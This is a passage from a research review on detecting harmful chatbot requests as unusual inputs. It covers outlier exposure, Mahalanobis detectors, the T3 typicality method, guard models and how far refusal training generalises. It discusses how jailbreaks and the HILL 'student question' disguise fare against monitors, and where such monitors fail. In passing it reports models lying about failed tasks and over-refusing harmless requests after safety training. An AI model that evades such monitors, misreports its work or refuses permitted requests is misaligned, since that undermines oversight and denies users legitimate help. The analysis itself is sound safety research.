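Here f_c(x′) is the probability the classifier gives to class c. With two classes, the loss on an outlier is 0.69 for a 50–50 answer and 2.31 for a 99–1 answer, so training discourages confident labels on outliers. λ sets the weight of this loss, and was 0.5 for images and 1 for text. At test time the detector flags an input if its highest class probability is low.

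The training outliers for small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied web collection. Those for larger images came from about 22,000 ImageNet classes, minus the standard 1,000, and those for text were sentences from Wikipedia. The test used other kinds of outlier, and the table averages the results over all of them. The false alarm columns give FPR@95 for images and the equivalent with 90% of outliers caught for text.

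| Familiar data | False alarms without exposure | With exposure | AUROC without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Small pictures, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| 200 ImageNet classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |
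| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Questions by type | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These are large improvements, and fine-tuning an existing classifier barely changed its ordinary accuracy. The text results are less relevant to refusal than they may appear, because the test outliers were texts such as restaurant reviews, emails and picture captions. A detector could recognise many of these by genre and vocabulary, without identifying what the writer wanted.

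The outliers may also not have been entirely new. The team removed every CIFAR image from the 80 million, but may have left other photographs of the same kinds of object. The ImageNet experiments were stricter because the team removed whole classes.

Exposure also partly fixed the likelihood problem. PixelCNN++, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.158 at detecting house numbers, far worse than guessing. Training it to give outliers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 pictures raised the AUROC to 0.758, but catching 95% of the house numbers still meant flagging 87% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

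### How few outliers are enough?

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that the set of outliers used in training can be tiny. In their tests, they treated one class in a dataset as normal and all the others as anomalies. They trained an ordinary two-way classifier to separate the normal class from random pictures, none of which came from the anomaly classes.

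On CIFAR-10, this simple method reached an average AUROC of 0.961 with the full supply of random pictures, compared with 0.901 for the best detector that used no outliers. With only 128 outliers, it was competitive with the best earlier methods. On 30 ImageNet classes, 64 outliers were enough for it to beat every earlier method, including one that had used tens of thousands.

Even a single class of outlier was useful. A network trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things that are not cars, although the test contained no beavers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each negative example differs from the positive class in its own way, since beavers, ships and horses evidently share many of the features that distinguish them from cars.

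Ruff and colleagues suspected that each photograph is so informative because it has structure at several scales, from fine texture to overall shape. When they blurred the fine detail in the 64 outlier images, performance dropped quickly. On handwritten digits, which have little such structure, a different classifier did better. It learns to place normal examples near a central point and outliers farther away, so it rejects anything far from the centre.

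These results may not carry over to harmful requests. The experiments used only images, so they don't show whether 64 sentences are as informative as 64 photographs. The normal class was also very narrow. When it is cars, for example, almost any other picture is an example of what to reject. With a chatbot, by contrast, acceptable requests cover nearly every subject, and the harmful ones are scattered among them.

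### Near and far outliers

The averages in the outlier exposure experiments hide large differences between kinds of outlier. The detailed results of Hendrycks and colleagues include these false alarm rates, again with 95% of outliers caught:

| Familiar data | Outliers in the test | Without exposure | With exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Icons and emojis | 11.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 28.8% | 4.8% |
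| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Places365 | 69 other kinds of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 67.3% | 11.6% |

After exposure to training outliers, classifiers easily caught distant outliers, even ones that looked nothing like those in training. The house-number classifier, for example, was exposed to natural photographs and then rejected emojis. But exposure barely helped a classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene to reject 69 others. The two CIFAR collections share no classes but contain similar things, such as "truck" in one and "pickup truck" in the other. Exposure helped the ten-class classifier reject the hundred classes, but barely helped the hundred-class classifier reject the ten.

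Closeness is not the whole explanation, because the Tiny ImageNet classifier became much better at rejecting other ImageNet classes. Its training outliers covered thousands of further classes from the same collection, so they may have closely resembled the test outliers. The experiment was not designed to separate the effect of this resemblance from other possible causes, such as differences in how the pictures were cropped.

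Variety among the training outliers mattered more than their number. When the CIFAR-10 classifier trained on outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, it scored 78.5% on a measure that combines precision with the share of outliers caught. The score rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Artificial outliers worked less well. A classifier trained on familiar pictures with added noise memorised the look of the noise. In another experiment, a network learned to generate outliers near the classifier's boundary, and false alarms on CIFAR-10 rose from 32.3% to 37.3%. Real, varied photographs reduced them to 11.8%.

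If training outliers are too easy to recognise, the network can learn to separate them from the familiar data by superficial cues and learn little else. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the team processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar data. Concentrating on difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly weakened detection of noise. A set of negative examples therefore needs a mix of examples that resemble acceptable inputs and examples that don't.

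### Do better classifiers reject more?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked in *Open-Set Recognition* whether specialised methods were needed. Across the standard tests, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on familiar classes and its AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar ones. The tests probably account for part of this correlation, since handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to tell apart from unfamiliar digits. On ImageNet alone, where different networks faced the same task, the correlation was 0.88 for difficult unknown classes and 0.63 for easy ones. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

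The team therefore improved the simplest detector by training its classifier for longer and with more varied distortions of the pictures. They also replaced the highest softmax probability with the highest raw score, the network's output before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If "dog" scores 12 and the only other class scores 9, softmax gives "dog" 95%, and it gives the same 95% if the scores are 2 and −1. The raw score preserves the fact that the network responded much less strongly to the second picture. On Tiny ImageNet, the hardest standard test, AUROC rose from a previously reported 0.577 to 0.830, above the best specialised methods. When the team gave a leading specialised method the same improved training, the average difference between the two almost vanished. Much of the apparent progress in open-set methods may therefore have come from better ordinary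 training.

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Better classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an unknown class. This makes the correlation plausible, but calibration in this sense concerns only inputs from the familiar distribution, so it doesn't ensure low confidence on other inputs.

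They also built harder tests by choosing unknown classes that resembled the known ones. For a classifier of bird species, AUROC was 0.883 on species that shared few visible features with the known birds and 0.793 on more similar species. On ImageNet, AUROC was five to six percentage points lower on the harder unknown classes. Raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points, although this raises openness from 18% to 59% by the formula of Scheirer and colleagues. On this evidence, the number of unfamiliar things a system may encounter matters much less than how closely they resemble familiar ones.

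One network, a vision transformer, did not follow the general trend. Vaze and colleagues note that it had an advantage because its pretraining data included the supposedly unseen classes. Only its later training, on the 1,000 known classes, left them out. A language model is in a similar position when its safety training omits a harm that it read about in pretraining. The result suggests that knowledge from pretraining can help a model reject a class missing from later training, though one network with a different design is weak evidence. For the bird test, the team avoided this overlap by pretraining on photographs of places.

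### The case against these detectors

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better scores and larger networks cannot fix the basic problem with out-of-distribution detection. A classifier's confidence reflects only its choice between known labels. Detectors that use the classifier's internal features measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training examples. This fails if the classifier never learned the features that distinguish the outliers.

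In one experiment, a network was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. A detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because telling the three training classes apart did not require the features that separate cats from dogs. OpenMax also relies on distance from a class average, so it would have the same difficulty.

Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to test how much information a network's features contain for telling familiar images from outliers. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a simple classifier to the features of both sets of images. A real detector never has the outliers in advance. Even the oracle made errors on the more difficult collections, which the paper calls irreducible. But the oracle could only draw a flat boundary, so a more flexible one might remove some of these errors.

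In a further experiment, the team used the outliers themselves to find which combinations of features best revealed them, and discarded the rest. This improved AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the features that worked best for one collection of outliers made the other collections harder to detect. Tuning a detector on known outliers may therefore make it worse at detecting unknown ones.

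The paper concludes that outlier exposure, larger models and an added "unseen" class all fail to fix the mismatch. This is consistent with the large gains in the earlier experiments, because a method can greatly improve average performance and still miss inputs whose features overlap with those of familiar inputs. Outlier exposure did fail on the additional scenes. The argument is strongest for networks trained only to separate a few known classes. It is weaker for a model with broader training, which may have learned the relevant distinctions for other reasons, though the developer still has to get the model to use them.

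### Open-set classification of text

Researchers have studied the problem less in text, although *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) lists several common tasks that require open-set methods. A customer-service program that sorts messages by intent must recognise a question outside its scope, and a program that attributes documents to known authors must reject an impostor.

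A classifier's accuracy on familiar text is a poor guide to how well it rejects new classes. In *MOSLD-Bench* (2026), a multilingual test in which new topics appear after training, the baseline classifier typically exceeded 90% accuracy on the topics it was trained on. It could do so because it was not updated after its initial training, and the figure does not measure how well it handles new topics.

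Some techniques from vision also transfer badly to text. A program can create an artificial outlier by slightly altering an image's pixels or the numbers a model uses to represent it, but text consists of separate words, and small numerical changes don't correspond to sentences. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (2022) therefore used a language model to write examples of new classes, and trained a classifier to be less confident on them. This could supply the near outliers that random text lacks. But a language model can only invent examples of a class it has some idea of, so the method still depends on negative knowledge, which comes from the language model's pretraining rather than from labelled outliers.

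## Can harmful requests be caught because they are unusual?

A detector could flag harmful requests without learning anything about harm if they look different enough from ordinary ones. Bai and colleagues tried this in 2022 as a side experiment on the data for their helpful and harmless assistant. Ganguly and colleagues defend a system based on the same idea in *Trust The Typical*.

### Measuring distance from helpful requests

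Bai and colleagues recorded a language model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces, for the prompts in their helpfulness data, which came from crowdworkers asking for ordinary help. They then computed the mean activations μ and the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. A new prompt with activations x gets this score, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

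score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The formula adjusts ordinary distance for the spread of the data. A prompt that differs from the mean by a given amount scores higher if helpful prompts vary little in that direction than if they vary a lot.

The team improved detection by subtracting a second distance. This one uses Σ_diag, which keeps the variance of each number and ignores the correlations between them:

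simplified relative score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose a layer has only two activations. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together.

| Activations of the prompt | Mahalanobis score | Score ignoring correlation | Simplified relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 17.8 | 32 | −14.2 |
| 1 and −1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

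The prompt in the top row has extreme values that fit the usual pattern, while the one below it has moderate values in an unusual combination. The top prompt is more unusual by the standard score, and the one below it is more unusual by the relative score. The relative score did better at every layer and model size tested, so unusual combinations were apparently a better sign of a harmful prompt than extreme values.

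The largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Using its middle layers, the detector reached an AUROC of about 0.85 without any harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues then tried outlier exposure with ten harmful prompts. They left the language model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations, repeating the ten prompts until they balanced the helpful ones. AUROC rose to 0.94. With ten harmful prompts, a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had reached with none.

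The ten prompts came from the same collection as the harmful prompts in the test, so this result doesn't show that ten examples of one harm help a detector recognise another. The collection came from a task in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, while the harmless prompts came from a different task. The detector may have learned to tell the two tasks apart, perhaps partly by tone or subject. The language model supplying the activations had presumably also been trained on text about many harms, so the system already had some information about harm.

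### Learning what is typical

*Trust The Typical*, which Ganguly and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, takes its name from the "typical set" of information theory. If a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times, the single most likely sequence is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, and nearly every real sequence contains some tails. An input can therefore be very likely and still atypical, like the house numbers that an image model rated as more likely than its own training data.

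Ganguly and colleagues argue that legitimate requests cluster in one region of a language model's representations, and that attacks must fall outside it because they have to depart from natural language to exploit the model's weaknesses. This is plausible for attacks that use gibberish or elaborate role-play, but less plausible when someone just asks how to forge a prescription.

Their system, T3, adapts a method that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues introduced in *Forte* (2024) to detect unfamiliar and computer-generated images. T3 works as follows:

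1. Three embedding models turn each prompt into lists of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. They do this for a reference set of safe prompts and for a batch of new ones.
2. Around each reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Around each new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts.
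3. For each new prompt, T3 computes the four features below. Three embedding models give 12 numbers in all.
4. A one-class detector, fitted only to the features of safe prompts, gives the new prompt a score for how atypical it is.

The four features are:

- **Precision:** 1 if the new prompt lies inside any reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density:** the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
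- **Recall:** the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- **Coverage:** 1 if the new prompt's ball contains any reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

To fit the detector, T3 splits the safe prompts in half and treats one half as if it were new. One version uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe feature lists. Another uses a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe lists with several overlapping bell curves and flags any list that is improbable under those curves.

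In this example, numbers on a line stand in for prompts. The reference prompts are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and k is 1, so each reference ball extends one unit on either side of its centre. The new batch contains 2.5, 3.5, 20 and 21.

| New prompt | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt at 2.5 lies inside two reference balls, and its own ball, which spans 1.5 to 3.5, contains the reference prompts 2 and 3. The ball around the prompt at 20 spans 19 to 21 and contains no reference prompt. A detector fitted to safe prompts would accept the prompt at 2.5 and flag the one at 20.

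### Hateful posts and plain questions

T3's results vary greatly between collections of harmful text. Each range in the table covers T3's two versions. DuoGuard, included for comparison, is a guard model trained to recognise categories of harm.

| Test set | Harmful examples | T3's AUROC | T3's FPR@95 | DuoGuard's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social-media posts | 0.989–0.994 | 2.0–2.5% | 0.827 |
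| Davidson | Hateful and offensive posts | 0.987–0.991 | 3.5–3.7% | 0.895 |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 0.958–0.968 | 15.8–17.3% | 0.824 |
| HarmBench | Harmful instructions | 0.758–0.810 | 58.5–67.0% | 0.801 |
| BeaverTails | Harmful questions to a chatbot | 0.608–0.728 | 78.5–87.6% | 0.853 |
| XSTest | Short, plainly worded questions | 0.580–0.679 | 81.4–87.6% | 0.842 |

T3 is far ahead on the posts and well ahead on AdvBench, but DuoGuard is clearly better on BeaverTails and XSTest.

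Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of the safe prompts, but some of the figures they report may be shares of the harmful prompts instead. In one test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, they report 22.17%, which matches 133 of the harmful prompts but again no whole number of the safe ones.

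The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it lets 95% of safe prompts through. If so, T3 misses about 2% of the OffensEval posts and more than 80% of the XSTest questions. The test sets rank in the same order under either reading, and AUROC is unaffected.

### How much of the success is style?

The safe reference set contains about 40,000 prompts from collections of chatbot instructions and questions, such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The safe prompts in the main tests came from the same collections. On OffensEval, T3 therefore had to separate offensive posts from harmless instructions, and a detector that could only tell posts from instructions would have scored very well. Adding harmless posts from the same sites to the test would show how much of the score depends on style.

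Style cannot fully explain T3's results, because AdvBench also consists of instructions and T3 did well on it. But T3 scored lower on the other collections of requests and questions, as one would expect if it did well on posts partly because of their form.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, the Mahalanobis distance applied to text embeddings, and the results support the same conclusion. Its AUROCs were 0.62 to 0.73 on six collections of posts, comments and web text, but 0.22 to 0.54 on six collections of harmful requests. The score for XSTest was 0.23, so by this measure the harmful questions usually looked more typical than the safe prompts. This may be because a short, direct question lies near the centre of a collection of instructions, while many harmless tasks are long or unusual.

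The team also tested safe and harmful text that barely differed in style or subject. They used pairs of chatbot replies from the data of Bai and colleagues, treating the reply that a crowdworker preferred as safe and the other as harmful. T3 and every other method tested scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the "safe" replies, many of which contain profanity, and conclude that their method depends on a carefully chosen reference set. The labels are also poor, because the less preferred of two replies is not necessarily harmful. In the earlier experiment, a distance-based detector reached 0.85, but it was comparing prompts from two different tasks rather than replies to the same prompts.

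The same data may have weakened T3 elsewhere. The paper's main text says the safe reference set contains no harmful examples, but the appendix lists Bai and colleagues' data as one of four sources for the toxicity and attack tests. If some of their crowdworkers' provocations entered the reference set, T3 would have learned to treat similar requests as typical.

### Two features depend on everyone else's requests

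Precision and density compare a new prompt only with the reference set. Recall and coverage also depend on the other prompts in the batch, because these determine the size of the new prompt's ball. In the example with numbers, suppose we remove 21 from the batch. The nearest new prompt to 20 is now 3.5, so the ball around 20 becomes much larger and includes the reference prompt 4. Recall rises from 0 to 0.25 and coverage from 0 to 1, so two of the prompt's four features now resemble those of a safe prompt, although the prompt itself has not changed.

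This matters because the low false-positive rate comes mostly from recall and coverage. When the team used only precision and density, FPR@95 was between 21% and 35% on four test sets. With only recall and coverage, it was between 0.1% and 4%, and with all four features, it was between 0.1% and 1.6%.

A benchmark can supply hundreds or thousands of harmful prompts, up to 10,000 in the toxicity tests. If T3 processes them together, each hateful post has other hateful posts close by, which keeps its ball small and free of reference prompts. A harmful request to a real chatbot would usually arrive among harmless ones, so its nearest neighbour in the batch might be an ordinary request, as in the example without 21.

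How much this affected the results depends on how the team composed its test batches. The conference poster by Ganguly and colleagues refers to computing the features on a "mixture distribution", and their earlier work on images likewise assumes a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. *Trust The Typical* doesn't report the proportions in its batches, so we can't infer from its scores how well T3 would detect one harmful request among thousands of safe ones.

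Safe prompts could also look atypical in small batches unless the developer refitted the detector for that batch size. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the average recall of a safe prompt is k ÷ n, where n is the number of new prompts. If they fit the detector on half of 40,000 safe prompts, n is 20,000, so average recall would be 625 times higher in a batch of 32. They ran T3 on batches of 32 to check text as a language model produced it. This slowed generation by only 1.5% with 500 prompts and 6% with 5,000, but they measured speed, not how many harms T3 caught.

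### The evidence in T3's favour

OR-Bench is a fairer test than the social-media posts. It contains harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse and toxic prompts they should refuse. Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested it on 1,500 others and 600 toxic ones. The better version of T3 reached an AUROC of 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. Nine other out-of-distribution detectors scored between 0.417 and 0.790.

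On this evidence, T3 can detect more than the difference between a post and an instruction, and its neighbourhood features improve on simpler measures of distance. Its FPR@95 of 22% to 25% was better than DuoGuard's 43.5% but worse than the 14.8% of Llama Guard, another guard model. T3 also had the advantage of training on harmless prompts from the same collection as the test. A developer could get the same advantage, but only after gathering the difficult harmless requests that users are likely to make.

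T3 also did well against HILL, a method that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. Using 1,250 Dolly prompts as its reference set, it distinguished 46 HILL attacks from 250 other Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the attacks still express harmful intent in atypical ways. But the test included no harmless questions written in the same style, so T3 may simply have flagged the student framing.

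T3's multilingual results are impressively consistent. One version, which used 30,000 safe prompts from OpenAssistant as its reference set, scored between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 languages of the toxicity test RTP-LX. DuoGuard's scores ranged from 0.825 in Russian to 0.993 in French. Ganguly and colleagues describe T3's training data as English and conclude that harmful content has a similar geometric signature in every language.

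However, the safe prompts they describe all come from OpenAssistant, with no matching set of harmless prompts for each language. A detector that flagged everything in Japanese would therefore get an excellent score for Japanese. This can't explain T3's score of 0.980 in English, but we can't tell from the other 13 scores whether T3 would flag a harmless Japanese question.

T3 needs little data. With only 500 safe prompts, one version had a high AUROC on most of the benchmarks. Larger embedding models did not help. With models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, T3's FPR@95 on OffensEval was 28% to 41%, far worse than the 2.0% to 2.5% in the main test.

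### Why rare harms produce many false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 2%. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 2,000 harmless ones. The two rates are T3's result on OffensEval, as the paper defines them.

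| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged requests are harmful, or about one in 22. If the published figure is instead the share of harmful prompts missed, the detector catches 98 harmful requests and flags 5% of the safe ones, or 4,995, so about one flagged request in 52 is harmful. If the detector still caught 95 harmful requests, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of its flags to be correct.

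The same arithmetic applies to guard models and to a chatbot's own refusals. False flags are a particular problem for typicality tests because they tend to fall on people whose requests least resemble the reference set, such as those with rare occupations or speakers of languages it omits. The same person may therefore be refused repeatedly.

False alarms do less damage if a flag leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. Ganguly and colleagues recommend combining T3 with slower methods that reason about intent. In the example, the slower system would then examine about 2,000 requests instead of 100,000. T3 is fast enough for this, taking roughly 60 to 156 milliseconds to check a batch of replies, while Llama Guard took from two-thirds of a second to more than two and a half seconds. But the slower system can't catch a harmful request that T3 rates as typical, because it never receives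 it.

### Unusual and harmful are different properties

To separate unusualness from harmfulness, an experiment has to include requests that are unusual but harmless. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, created such requests by translating safe conversations into Swahili.

They trained a guard model on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out several known kinds of failure. They then added a Mahalanobis detector, which measured how far a conversation's activations lay from those of the safe training conversations. They set each system's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The figures below are for monitors built on the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 9B.

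| Conversations | Flagged by the guard model alone | Flagged with the Mahalanobis detector added |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Replies containing insecure computer code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

How unusual a request is gives some information about whether it is harmful. The Mahalanobis detector helped the guard model catch many more jailbreaks, and it raised the average across seven unfamiliar kinds of failure from 31.3% to 38.1%. Most of these seven involve misconduct by the assistant, such as lying about a failed task, so the jailbreak result is the most relevant to harmful requests. But the combined system flagged harmless Swahili more often than jailbreaks, and it missed nearly all the insecure code. Feng and colleagues suggest that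 a model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training set. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to detectors trained on a few classes of image.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the share of such conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, without reducing the average share of failures caught. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily correct such errors. The fix worked because someone had noticed the problem and checked that the added conversations were harmless. A developer who relies on typicality doesn't have to catalogue every harm, but must keep cataloguing harmless uses, because the system will wrongly flag the ones that are missing.

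Evaluations can also fail to separate the two properties. When Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on the WildGuardMix dataset, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial". Flagging a harmless prompt with adversarial wording therefore improved T3's score, even though it would have been a false alarm for a chatbot's user.

How unusual a request looks depends on the reference set. Twenty examples made Swahili much less unusual to the detector, though the conversations had been just as harmless before. Harm depends on what someone could do with the answer, which a list of ordinary requests doesn't directly show. A detector that measures distance from such a list may flag both the beekeeper with a diseased colony and the swindler who wants a cloned-voice script, and it may pass a plainly worded question about forging a prescription. To treat these three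 people correctly, a system needs some knowledge of what the answers could be used for, either from labelled examples of harm or from the text a model was trained on.

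## How far does refusal training reach beyond its own examples?

A modest set of examples might be enough for safety training if a language model learns something more general from them. Otherwise, developers have to anticipate every harmful request. Researchers have tested how far the training generalizes by changing the language, the category of harm or the wording between training and testing.

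### Training without any examples of harm

Bai and colleagues built training sets of 42,000 comparisons each from their crowdworkers' judgements. Across the sets, the share of comparisons about harmlessness rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained preference models on each set and measured how often a model gave the better reply the higher score.

A model that had learned nothing relevant to harm would score about 50% on harmlessness. Models trained only on helpfulness scored far below that, so they consistently preferred the more harmful reply. They had presumably learned plenty about crime and cruelty in pretraining, but nothing in the helpfulness comparisons linked that knowledge to a lower score for a reply.

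A small share of harmlessness data made a large difference. In the bigger models, average accuracy on the two tests rose steeply once the mixture contained some of each kind, then levelled off. The team also tried keeping all the data and raising the weight of the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10. This reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

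Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the replies accordingly, and that larger models are better at identifying it. If so, harmful examples mainly teach the model to recognise a kind of conversation, and it may not need separate examples of each harm. But the harmful conversations in training and testing came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how far this recognition extends.

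### Languages missing from the safety data

The clearest evidence that refusal training reaches beyond its own examples is that it carries over to new languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, harmful requests succeeded almost as rarely in the 16 languages missing from the safety data as in the 44 it covered.

The team made its data from templates. A language model replaced the words that made an English request harmful with a labelled gap, such as "illicit substance", translated the rest, and then filled the gap in the new language. Filling the same gap with something innocent produced a harmless request with the same structure. The training requests came from 2,000 English originals and the test requests from 200 others in a different collection, so the two sets differed in more than language.

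The team then trained three small open models to refuse the harmful versions and answer the harmless ones. The table shows the share of translated harmful requests that each model complied with, excluding English.

| Model | Trained languages, before | After | Missing languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
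| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The gaps after training are small in absolute terms, although Apertus complied about twice as often in the missing languages. The averages also include some languages where training helped much less. Apertus's compliance fell from 9.3% to 1.3% in Welsh, but only from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu.

Including a language in the safety data didn't guarantee success either. Olmo's compliance with harmful requests in Amharic, one of the training languages, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Perhaps the original model wrote Amharic too badly to give harmful help, and the training improved its Amharic more than its ability to refuse, but the study did not test this.

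Safety training also made Olmo refuse more harmless requests. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8% on average across languages other than English, and from 8.8% to 36.1% in Belarusian, which was missing from the safety data. Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Over-refusal rose only slightly in Llama and fell in Apertus.

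All three models had already been through their developers' post-training, and even before the extra training they complied with at most 16% of the requests in the missing languages. The experiment therefore shows that additional safety training carries over to other languages, which is easier than teaching a model to refuse in a language from scratch. Results varied more when the team tested larger models as their developers had released them. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English originals but 13.7% of the translations, while Llama 3.3 70B complied with 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translations.

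### Categories of harm

Researchers could test directly whether refusal extends to an unseen category of harm by training a model to refuse every category except one, then measuring how often it refuses that one. Two studies from 2026 offer indirect evidence by looking inside trained models for components that different harms share.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the parameters that a model uses to produce harmful answers. They collected such answers from versions of each model whose safeguards they had bypassed, then gave each parameter w this score:

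score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on the harmful answers, which is lower when the model assigns them higher probability. ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. If w is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, the score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so removing the parameter would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answers less probable.

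The team set the parameters with the most negative scores to zero, except those important for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, even under attacks that disabled refusal, and most other abilities remained.

The researchers selected parameters using one kind of harm and tested the model on another, leaving out examples that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the parameters selected for malware also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly every other pairing of categories gave a similar result. The sets of parameters for different harms overlapped considerably but shared almost nothing with the set for answering trivia questions.

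This concerns producing harmful answers, which is a different ability from refusing. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger. They also refused harmless requests more often, including ordinary questions about personal finance. But if different harms depend on shared components, training on some of them could plausibly affect the rest.

Orgad and colleagues found that these components were much easier to separate from useful abilities in safety-trained models. Across checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a separation that went beyond refusal appeared only when developers began training the model to prefer good answers over bad ones. Safety training may therefore have helped create the grouping. That training probably covered every category tested, so a category it omitted might not have joined the group.

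Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined how models represent harmful requests. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed as little as possible, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis indoors and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. For each of 11 categories, they subtracted the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. The result is a list of numbers, v_c, that represents harm in that category. A mixture of all the categories gave a general harm direction, g, scaled to length 1. They then removed the general part from each category:

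category residual = v_c − (v_c · g) g

With only two activations, if v_c is (3, 4) and g is (1, 0), the residual is (0, 4).

If the general direction contained everything the model represents about harmfulness, the residual would contain only the subject matter. Park and colleagues tested this by adding each residual to a model's activations while it processed harmless instructions, and asking the model whether the instructions could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content often changed the answer to yes in all three models tested. Four others, including physical harm and privacy violation, had smaller effects, and the remaining five had little or none.

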